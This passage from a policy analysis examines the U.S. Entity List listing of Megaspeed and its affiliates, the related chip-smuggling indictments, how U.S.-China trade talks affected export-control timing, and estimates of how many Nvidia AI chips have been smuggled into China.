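Bessent was more open about the policy dispute. On November 13 he told CNBC that the Treasury, the Defense and State Departments and the U.S. Trade Representative had favored a listing "for months", "but Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). The Financial Times had reported that the Energy Department also favored it. Commerce had delayed the decision, saying it needed more information, according to a Hong Kong summary of the Financial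 Times report (now財經, 2026, *黃仁勳出軌丨美商務部據報推遲將Megaspeed列貿易黑名單*).

If both accounts are right, the positions were as follows.

| Agency | Role on the End-User Review Committee | Reported position on listing Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Chair, with a vote | Wanted more information |
| Defense | Member, with a vote | In favor |
| State | Member, with a vote | In favor |
| Energy | Member, with a vote | In favor, according to the Financial Times |
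| Treasury | Takes part where appropriate | In favor |
| U.S. Trade Representative | None | In favor, according to Bessent |

A majority vote is enough to add a company to the Entity List, and Defense, State and Energy have three of the four regular votes. Any of them could have proposed Megaspeed, so it is unclear why they would have had to wait for Commerce.

Officials may have argued for a listing in meetings without sending the committee's chair the formal proposal that starts the process. Or Commerce may have held a proposal back. The 30-day deadline for a vote starts only when the chair, who is a Commerce official, circulates the proposal. After the vote, BIS drafts and publishes the rule. Bessent's remark about the pen fits either step.

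The other departments may also have expected to win the vote but lose on appeal. Commerce could have appealed as far as President Trump. Lutnick reportedly worried that action against Megaspeed would escalate the trade war with China, and an appeal would have let him make that case to Trump directly.

Bessent's public statement is the best evidence that Commerce held up the listing, because it comes from a cabinet member speaking on the record. He is not neutral, since he and Lutnick had both wanted to run the Treasury and had clashed over trade. But according to Public Trust Tracker, Trump, who was defending Lutnick at the time, also said of Lutnick on November 16, "He might have delayed it."

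### What the criminal investigation explains

Prosecutors often have good reason to ask other agencies to pause their investigations. If BIS and FBI agents interview the same witness separately, defense lawyers can use any differences between the two accounts. A regulator's questions can also show a suspect what the government knows. The Justice Department's request is therefore enough to explain the pause in Commerce's inquiry. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) noted that prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11, but complex export cases often take more than a year.

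The criminal case might also justify some delay in listing Megaspeed. If prosecutors already suspected a link between Megaspeed and Super Micro's customers in the winter of 2025, a listing then could have alerted Liaw and Sun, who were both where U.S. agents could arrest them in March 2026. Waiting a few months to make two arrests would have been reasonable, especially as Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

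The secrecy is much harder to explain after March. Alice Huang had known about the investigation since agents interviewed her in June 2025, and newspapers had reported it in October. The arrests then warned everyone who had done business with Liaw. Prosecutors may still have hoped to catch another suspect who was traveling, but BIS waited eight more months.

The reported reasons for the delay do not fit this explanation either. The Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to pause its investigation, but nobody has reported that it asked Commerce to delay the listing. Commerce reportedly said it lacked information, which is a different reason from deferring to prosecutors. The two departments' joint statement described the criminal investigation as active but did not mention the Entity List. BIS listed Megaspeed six days later, so an open criminal case did not prevent the listing.

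Commerce's claim that it needed more information is also hard to believe for the whole period. To list a company, the committee needs only specific facts that point to a significant risk. By the summer of 2025, officials could have learned that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed after Megaspeed refused to open boxes. They had also interviewed its chief executive and inspected its premises. The inspection may have found nothing wrong, and better evidence may have arrived in November 2026. But no new evidence is publicly known from the 18 days between the alleged Situation Room exchange and the listing, and political pressure on Lutnick rose sharply during that time.

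How much the delay mattered depends on whether Megaspeed was still getting chips. Nvidia's "no sell" decision covered only Nvidia's own sales, so server makers and resellers could still have supplied Megaspeed. BIS could have stopped them with is-informed letters, which it does not have to publish. If it sent none, suppliers who did not know about Nvidia's decision had no official warning against selling to Megaspeed.

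### The seven companies and Alibaba's objection

The rule that BIS filed on November 23, Federal Register document 2026-23999, covers seven companies in three countries:

- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore)
- **Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand)

("PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, but Bot Mutiny places this one in Malaysia.)

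According to Bot Mutiny, BIS gave one reason for all seven companies, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, and did not claim that any diversion had occurred. Suppliers now need a license to send the companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

The effect on chip supplies was smaller than it would have been a year earlier because, four days before, the November 2026 rule had introduced a license requirement for most advanced chip sales in all three countries. BIS named the affiliates, so it did not have to rely on its suspended 50 percent rule.

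Apex belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. It is registered at Lazada One, a Singapore building that Alibaba and its online shopping subsidiary Lazada lease (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues". It says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

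Even if that is true, it does not fully answer BIS, which listed Apex for what it might do in the future as well as what it might already be doing. The listing is hard to rebut because BIS gave only a short reason, without identifying a shipment, contract or date that Alibaba could dispute. If Alibaba showed that every chip Apex ever received is still in its rack, the committee could still reply that the risk remains.

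Courts also have very little power to review a listing, so requesting removal is more practical for Alibaba than suing. Alibaba could support the request with serial numbers and an inspection, but every member agency would have to agree.

The listing does not cover Alibaba itself, one of the buyers that Washington had approved for Nvidia's H200. The government was willing to let Alibaba have licensed chips in China while treating its Singapore subsidiary as a diversion risk. Approved sales come with conditions on who may use the chips, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The difference in treatment suggests that officials were more worried about a supply route they could not monitor than about Alibaba having the chips.

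### The charges against Shuwei Shao

On December 8, 2026, the Department of Justice announced a superseding indictment in the New York server case, *United States v. Liaw*, No. 26 Cr. 100. It adds Shuwei Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, and alleges that the conspirators diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. According to Oreskovic, this was apparently the first time U.S. law enforcement had officially linked Megaspeed to alleged chip smuggling.

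Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. Attorney General Todd Blanche alleged that Shao used his own companies to hide whom the orders were really for (ChinaTechNews.com, *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). The Justice Department said one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Jamie McDonald, the U.S. attorney in Manhattan, said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

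The military connection makes the case more serious, but prosecutors do not need it for a conviction, because sending the servers to an ordinary internet company in China would also have required a license. The allegation also does not establish that the diverted servers were used for missile work, since Shao's parts business and his server orders could have been separate.

Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three conspiracy counts, one each for conspiring to violate ECRA, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). The maximum prison terms the Justice Department gave for those charges in March add up to 30 years. Liaw is awaiting trial. Neither Shao nor Chang is known to be in custody.

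Sun is not among the three defendants in the new indictment, and there is no public explanation for his absence. A defendant who is left out of a superseding indictment has often pleaded guilty or agreed to cooperate, but prosecutors can also pursue the original charges against him separately or drop them. Sun would be a valuable witness if he cooperated, because he allegedly dealt with the brokers and helped prepare the dummy servers himself.

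The $2.5 billion figure in the March indictment is the value of everything that Company-1 bought, but news reports often attach it to Megaspeed. For example, Viviani (2026) is headlined *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*.

| Amount | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia processors | New York Times, October 2025 |
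| About $2.5 billion | Servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025 | March 2026 indictment |
| At least $510 million | Company-1's servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of 2025 | March 2026 indictment |
| More than 1,000 servers | Servers in the case against Shao | Inquisitr, December 2026 |
| At least $7.5 billion | Nvidia chips that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary allegedly shipped to China over two years | The Information, cited by Rogelberg in November 2026 |

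In the Georgia case, 750 servers were to cost about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. At that price, 1,000 servers would cost $227 million, less than a tenth of $2.5 billion. Shao's servers could have been more expensive, but his orders probably account for only part of the total. The $7.5 billion estimate is three times the largest amount prosecutors have alleged, and no court has tested it.

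It is also unclear how Megaspeed relates to Company-1. According to the March indictment, Company-1 posed as the end user. In December, prosecutors said others bought servers on Megaspeed's behalf. This suggests that they are separate companies, with Megaspeed further down the supply chain. That arrangement would have let Megaspeed obtain Nvidia chips without Nvidia seeing its name on the order.

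If so, the "no sell" list had an obvious weakness. Jensen Huang made a similar point in his Senate testimony, saying that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". This explains why Nvidia might have missed a particular shipment, but not why it kept selling to Megaspeed itself for months after the first records request.

### Why BIS wrote of risk and prosecutors of diversion

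Within 15 days of each other, BIS wrote of a "significant risk" of diversion and prosecutors alleged that diversion for Megaspeed had taken place. These statements are compatible because the committee needed only reasonable cause to see a future risk, while the grand jury needed probable cause that Shao, Liaw and Chang had already committed crimes. Prosecutors still have to prove those crimes at trial.

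BIS may have chosen the weaker wording because it was enough, as it had been for Fujian Jinhua in 2018. Grand jury secrecy could also have kept the prosecutors' best evidence from the committee. If officials knew more charges were coming, they also had reason not to publish details that might alert a suspect.

It is unclear whether the new indictment or the Entity List designation came first. The Justice Department announced the unsealing of the indictment on December 8, so the grand jury had returned it before then. If it did so before November 23, BIS listed Megaspeed while a charge about the company's alleged supply chain was under seal, much as it had listed Jinhua. If the grand jury voted later, the listing may have ended any chance prosecutors had of surprising Shao.

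As of December 8, prosecutors had not publicly charged Megaspeed or Alice Huang, though a sealed charge could exist. They had not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part. To convict Megaspeed, prosecutors would have to show that someone acting for the company willfully joined the scheme, at least partly for the company's benefit. Proof that Shao bought servers on Megaspeed's behalf would not be enough if its managers believed the servers would stay in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the conspirators exchanged messages about delivery addresses in China with Company-1's executives. Such messages would make that defense very hard to believe, but prosecutors have not publicly attributed any to Megaspeed.

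## How do trade talks and politics affect the timing?

Lutnick reportedly worried that action against Megaspeed would escalate the trade war with China. The same concern seems to have delayed many other Entity List additions. After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in October 2025, BIS added nobody to the list for at least nine months, while prosecutors kept announcing chip-smuggling cases.

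### Enforcement dates and the talks

Trade talks alone did not stop BIS from adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. BIS made 82 additions in March 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It made the next 32 on September 12, two days before trade talks opened in Madrid. Kharon, a company that sells data on trade risks, counted 23 Chinese companies among those 32. BIS added another 29 on October 8.

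The Entity List additions stopped after Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Fortune (2025) reported that under the truce, China agreed to pause its controls on rare-earth magnets in exchange for the U.S. rolling back recent export curbs.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote on July 29, 2026 that there had still been no new additions, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). (One of her questions mentions four additions in 2026, but she probably meant the four Federal Register updates she had cited earlier.)

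| Date | U.S.-China diplomacy | Entity List | Chip-smuggling cases made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | – | 82 additions | – |
| May to July 2025 | Talks in Geneva, London and Stockholm | – | – |
| August 2025 | – | – | California (ALX Solutions) |
| September 2025 | Talks in Madrid | 32 additions; affiliates rule | – |
| October 2025 | Talks in Kuala Lumpur; Busan summit | 29 additions | – |
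| November 2025 | Truce measures take effect | Affiliates rule suspended | Florida |
| December 8, 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | – | Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) |
| March 2026 | Trump plans to visit Beijing in April | – | New York and Georgia |
| May 2026 | New dates for the Beijing visit, May 14–15 | – | – |
| September 2026 | Trump-Xi summit | None known | – |
| October 1, 2026 | – | None known | California (Lui) |
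| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 7 additions, November 23 | – |
| December 8, 2026 | – | None known | New York (Shao added) |

Prosecutors announced the New York and Georgia cases weeks before Trump was due in Beijing, which is the best evidence that diplomacy did not control their timing. But neither case named a Chinese company that received the chips, so Beijing had less reason to object than it would to the listing of Chinese companies.

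A Defense Department list of companies that it says aid China's military followed the diplomatic calendar more closely. In early February 2026, the department posted a version naming Alibaba, BYD and Baidu, then withdrew it days later without explanation, according to the Institute for China-America Studies, or ICAS (2026). Trump was preparing for his April trip at the time. On June 8, after the new dates for the visit, the department published an updated list that again included Alibaba and Baidu. The evidence against those two companies is unlikely to have changed enough to explain both reversals.

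### Reports that officials held listings back

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that BIS had been told in recent months to avoid tough moves on China. It cited eight people, including current and former U.S. officials, according to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither the White House nor Commerce answered its request for comment, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025). BIS added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List less than two months later, so any such instruction was not absolute.

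Reuters reported in June 2026, citing two sources, that the End-User Review Committee had approved companies for the Entity List but that Commerce had not published the listings (carried in Malay Mail as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, 2026). More than 100 companies were waiting, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. A third source said officials had identified dozens of other Chinese companies in 2025 for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and BIS had not listed them either.

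According to the same report, Kessler had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

If the Reuters account is right, it may also explain why three departments that together hold a majority on the committee could not get Megaspeed listed. The committee's 30-day deadline covers only the vote, so Commerce can lose the vote and still delay publication.

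Officials have given conflicting answers about whether they bargain with export controls. In June 2025, Kessler told a congressman that he had not approved any controls to gain leverage in trade talks, and that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy. A month later, after the government agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, Lutnick said of the chips, "We put [them] in the trade deals with the magnets." Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip". A letter from two senior Democrats quotes all three men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

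Kessler's denial and the other two statements could all be true, because BIS might impose a control for security reasons and the White House might later give it up in trade talks. In April 2026, Lutnick told senators that the affiliates rule was smart to consider but was "part of the balance of that full trade agreement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). His statement is close to an official admission that a diversion rule was part of a trade bargain.

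Kessler defended his agency's record by citing penalties instead of listings. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The settlements he named were with two American companies, Applied Materials and Cadence, and a German one, Bosch. Fining a Western supplier carries less diplomatic risk than listing its Chinese customer. But fines are a poor substitute for listings, because most of this year's enforcement actions up to late June depended on the customer already being on the Entity List.

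### What a coincidence in time can prove

The gap in listings is too long to be a matter of luck. If BIS had kept up its 2018–2024 average of one set of additions every 35 days and the dates were random, the chance of no addition in the 260 days between October 9, 2025 and June 26, 2026 would be e^(−260/35), or about 1 in 1,700. Under the second Trump administration, BIS had already slowed to about one set of additions every 65 days. Even at that pace, the chance would be e^(−4), or about 1 in 55. (Real listings are not random, so these figures are only rough.)

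The arithmetic does not show why BIS stopped adding names to the Entity List. Miller & Chevalier also mention heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Warren wrote that Commerce had lost about a fifth of its staff, and that license applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Those problems could slow listings too. BIS listed entities in Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates in September 2025, and a freeze aimed only at China would not explain why it has listed none there since.

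The Reuters report is better evidence for a political explanation than the dates are. A shortage of investigators cannot explain why Commerce failed to publish listings the committee had already approved. The report relies on unnamed sources, but its details fit Lutnick's public statements.

A single announcement near a meeting is little evidence that trade talks affected its timing. About three in five days between March 2025 and early December 2026 fell within a month of a meeting in the table, so dates chosen without regard to the meetings would still fall near one more often than not.

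A better test is whether an agency had finished its work and then waited. An email asking Commerce to hold an approved listing until after a summit would be strong evidence of such a delay. A listing the week after a summit would be much weaker evidence, because the committee might have approved it only the day before.

### The two announcements of December 8, 2025

Hours after prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving H200 chips, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the same model. U.S. Attorney Nicholas Ganjei had said that day that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology", according to Axios' *DOJ*. Trump said the government would take a 25 percent cut of the sales.

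The simplest explanation is that nobody coordinated the announcements. Agents arrested the last of the three men on Wednesday, December 3, and prosecutors announced the case the following Monday, which is a normal interval. Trump's decision had a different origin. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) presented it as a test of how far he would go to steady relations with Xi. Prosecutors wanted publicity to deter other smugglers, but according to The Wire China (2026), the H200 controversy overshadowed their case.

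Critics can attack either the smuggling prosecutions or the president's decision to allow chip sales to China by pointing to the other. They can argue that he should not allow the sales if the chips are as dangerous as Ganjei said, or that the smuggling charges look harsh if the chips are safe enough to sell. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued against the sales before Congress in January 2026, saying they would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

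Prosecutors can reply that exporting H200s without a license is a crime even though licensed sales are allowed. Licensed sales come with quantity limits, testing and customer checks, all of which smugglers evade. In February, Lutnick said Nvidia "must live with" those terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

This reply answers the legal question of guilt, but the contrast could still matter at sentencing. The federal guidelines generally start at level 26 for an export crime that evaded national security controls, or 63 to 78 months in prison for a first offender before adjustments. Other export violations start at level 14, or 15 to 21 months. A defendant would have trouble avoiding the higher level because the chips were under national security controls at the time. But the guidelines also let the judge consider how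 much the crime threatened U.S. security, and defense lawyers can argue that the president's later actions suggest the threat was limited.

### Who can trade a listing or a prosecution

The president can legally bargain with Entity List decisions. ECRA allows export controls that significantly further U.S. foreign policy, a purpose broad enough to include a deal over rare earths. The Democrats who wrote to Lutnick argued that Congress wanted controls to protect security, and that trading them away would make allies less willing to adopt controls of their own. Trump could answer that American weapons makers need rare earths, so getting them is also a security goal. A court is unlikely to settle the argument because judges have little power to review these decisions.

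Criminal cases are supposed to be independent of trade talks and politics. Since the 1970s, Justice Department policies have restricted White House contacts about particular prosecutions, and career prosecutors are expected to decide on the evidence. But an administration can change these policies, and the president can fire the attorney general. In December 2018, Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in the case against Huawei's Meng Wanzhou if it helped him get a trade deal with China. He is not known to have done so, and prosecutors continued to seek her extradition.

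Trump intervened in the ZTE case, where the punishment was a Commerce order. In May 2018 he announced that he and Xi were working to get the company "back into business, fast", and Commerce reached a new settlement with ZTE the next month. The administration could reverse the order without a court's approval. After an indictment, prosecutors usually need a judge's permission to drop the charges, although judges rarely refuse.

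### Domestic pressure and the November 2026 rule

Domestic politics probably explains the November 2026 measures better than diplomacy does. In July, the policy news service Legis1 (2026) predicted that the listing freeze would last at least through the fall, because the affiliates rule was suspended until November 9. BIS extended the suspension on November 5, yet it listed Megaspeed 18 days later. By then the Nvidia scandal had made it politically damaging for Lutnick not to act.

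The listing came a few days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so officials may have waited for the summit to end. It also came hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned less than two weeks earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. All seven listed companies were in Southeast Asia, though one belonged to Alibaba, so the administration could respond to the scandal without naming a company in China.

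Officials do not always avoid tough measures before a summit. BIS released its rule on remote access on November 15, days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule restricts Chinese companies much more broadly than the Megaspeed listing does. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed this rule, which was unusual even though agencies often draft rules together. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed. Commerce may have been giving him credit, or making clear who should answer for any trouble the rule caused with Beijing and the chip industry.

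Either way, the statement is good evidence that Commerce had lost control of at least one major decision. It is weaker evidence of a lasting shift, because BIS still issued the rule and will decide on the licenses. Lutnick also has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026).

Giving the Treasury more influence could make export controls easier to trade away in negotiations. Lutnick told senators in April that Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer handled the China talks while he focused "on the rest of the world". But according to Bessent, he and Greer's office both favored listing Megaspeed. If so, the officials closest to the talks wanted the listing, while Lutnick's Commerce Department, which was less involved in the talks, held it up.

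### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly asked for explanations. In November 2025, eight Democratic senators led by Ron Wyden told Trump that he had made export controls "a chip to bargain away", MeriTalk reported. In February 2026, two House Democrats asked Lutnick which measures against China he had paused and who had ordered the pause (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers on Reported Pause*, 2026). Warren's July letter asked for answers by August 12 on whether BIS had refused to list more than 100 companies and whether the End-User Review Committee was still meeting regularly.

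Members of the minority party usually cannot force an agency to answer, but ECRA lets the senior minority member of a committee that oversees export controls demand licensing information that BIS keeps confidential. Warren invoked a statutory power to demand information about chip controls on July 23. The committee generally has to keep confidential licensing information secret too, so the public may learn nothing from it.

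Laws and bills would go further, but the main ones deal with licenses or informants:

- **Export control transparency law:** Trump signed it in August 2025. It requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on license applications involving listed companies in China and certain other countries.
- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** It would give Congress time to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. Lawmakers called for such oversight at a January 2026 hearing, according to Citizen Portal's *House Foreign Affairs hearing* (2026), an automated summary. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill later that month.
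- **Stop Stealing Our Chips Act:** This Senate bill from 2025 would reward and protect people who report export violations. Representative Julie Johnson pressed Kessler on the lack of whistleblower protections in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Julie Johnson's *Johnson in Committee* (2026).

Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

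None of these measures would require BIS to publish a listing that the committee had approved. Congress could set a deadline, or require BIS to report every approved listing it had held for more than, say, 60 days. It could also attach such a condition to the increase Kessler requested in the enforcement unit's budget, from $122 million to $301 million. Members of both parties used that hearing to press him about the missing listings.

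### The case for letting the president choose the moment

A fixed deadline could force the government to act at a dangerous time. On June 22, 2026, two weeks after the Defense Department published its list of Chinese military companies, China imposed restrictions on 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) called this a likely response to the list. Restrictions on rare earths could do far more damage. Wendy Cutler, a former U.S. trade negotiator, said that China's willingness to use this leverage "ties the president's hands", according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. A president might reasonably delay listing a small reseller to keep American factories supplied with rare-earth magnets.

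Discretion over timing also protects criminal investigations, because a listing at the wrong moment can prevent an arrest. And if smugglers knew that BIS had to publish a listing within 60 days of a vote, they could take 60 days without one after an inspection as a sign that they were safe.

Waiting to list companies causes problems that the president may not see. American suppliers can keep selling to a company that the committee has already judged a risk, because nobody has told them about the risk. One of Reuters' sources said that listing obscure companies matters most for this reason. If the United States stops listing Chinese companies whenever China threatens its rare-earth supplies, Beijing has a strong reason to repeat the threat.

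Congress could reduce these problems without taking the decision away from the president by having BIS give its oversight committees a confidential reason for each delay and a date for reviewing it. Lawmakers could then tell whether a listing was delayed for an arrest, for a summit or for no good reason. The report would not have to reveal the suspect's travel plans or alert the network.

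## Do these tools reduce chip smuggling?

Smugglers probably moved more AI chips into China in 2025 than in 2024, even though investigators and prosecutors were busier. The United States also tightened its export rules in April 2025, which made smuggling more profitable, so the increase does not prove that enforcement failed. There is good evidence that enforcement disrupts particular networks, but much less that it reduces the total number of chips smuggled.

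### How many chips have reached China?

The most detailed recent estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power.

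Epoch AI made the estimate by blending two others. For the first, it listed alleged cases from indictments and news reports, discounted them for claims that might be false or overstated, and scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sold in a year, which gave 700,000.

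Both methods depend on numbers that nobody knows. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected 25 percent of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If the known cases added up to 100,000 chips, the true total would be 1 million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent. The assumed sales per dealer vary even more, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

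Two entries, the New York server case and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in the list of known cases. The Megaspeed entry is based on about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses. If that is right, the total for known cases would shrink by about two-fifths. Epoch AI's estimate would fall by less, because it already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

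Earlier estimates were lower, though the ranges overlap. CNAS (2025) covered only 2024 and estimated a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that work to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
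| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| CNAS | 2024 only | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the gray market, the other two probably did too.

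Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have more reason to lie to customs officers in Malaysia than in China, where selling the chips is legal. The $3.2 billion gap would cover about 100,000 chips at the prices in the New York case. Some of the gap could be innocent, since countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a third port.

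The smuggled share also depends on what counts as Chinese computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is just under a quarter of that total. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half.

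According to Epoch AI, the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. These figures end before the New York arrests, the Megaspeed listing and the November 2026 rule, so they cannot show whether any of those reduced smuggling. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through purchases by universities.

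### Comparing the total with the criminal cases

The six U.S. investigations that prosecutors have made public involve a little over $3.1 billion in alleged purchases, orders and payments. The New York case works out at about $31,000 per chip, using Epoch AI's count. At that price, 466,000 chips would cost about $14.5 billion. The alleged total is about a fifth of that amount, but this does not show that prosecutors have caught a fifth of the trade.

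The main problem with that calculation is that it is circular. Epoch AI built its estimate partly from the same criminal cases, assuming a detection rate of 25 percent, so dividing the value of the cases by the estimated total mostly reproduces that rate.

The two amounts also cover different things. The $3.1 billion includes the Georgia order, which never shipped, and New York servers that may not have reached China. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a way to authorize chips over mobile networks, reports that the $300 million California case involves RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming processors as well as data center chips. Epoch AI's total includes cases that American prosecutors have not brought, such as one in Singapore involving an estimated 10,000 chips.

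Even a reliable ratio would measure how much smuggling the government had discovered, rather than how much it had prevented.

### Do arrests and seizures deter smugglers?

If enforcement deters smuggling, chips should be harder to get in China, and buyers there should pay a larger markup over the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times that price, and in one alleged deal chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. The markup suggests that export controls have made the chips scarce in China, but it also gives people a reason to risk smuggling them. "The money is just too good," Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors gray markets for chips, told Gerut.

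A single measurement of the markup on smuggled chips cannot separate the effect of arrests from that of the export rules. Comparing prices before and after a major case would give better evidence, but a change in licensing policy could affect prices more than the case did. In April 2025, Washington began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over about three months. When Washington eased the H20 restriction in July, gray market demand appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI.

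Licensed H200 sales might similarly take business away from smugglers, as The Wire China suggested early in 2026. But Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy, and the more powerful Blackwell chips remain off limits. Chinese financing filings reportedly show that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. (Moonshot disputes the filings.)

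In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu kept buying chips after agents detained his shipment in Atlanta, but his business became more complicated when he switched to a relabeling operation around New York. That operation used a group chat with 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have exposed it, and by May someone had tipped off the agents.

Deterrence probably works better on smugglers than on buyers in China. Grunewald told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists who already run a legitimate trading company and discover that they can make more money from AI chips. They have a business to lose and often live where American agents can arrest them, while a buyer in Shenzhen has much less to fear from a case in Houston.

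### What suppliers and listed companies do

A supplier's refusal can stop a deal, as it did in the Georgia case, but only if the buyer cannot find another supplier. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies after Nvidia itself stopped selling to it, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). If so, BIS's delay in listing Megaspeed did real harm.

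One possible source was Aivres, previously one of Megaspeed's main suppliers and the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. U.S. companies can still sell AI chips to Aivres without a license because a sale inside the United States is not an export, and the End-User Review Committee cannot add Aivres to the Entity List if the company is organized under U.S. law. Until November 2026, Aivres also generally needed no license to resell the chips to a Singapore company that was not on the list and had no Chinese parent.

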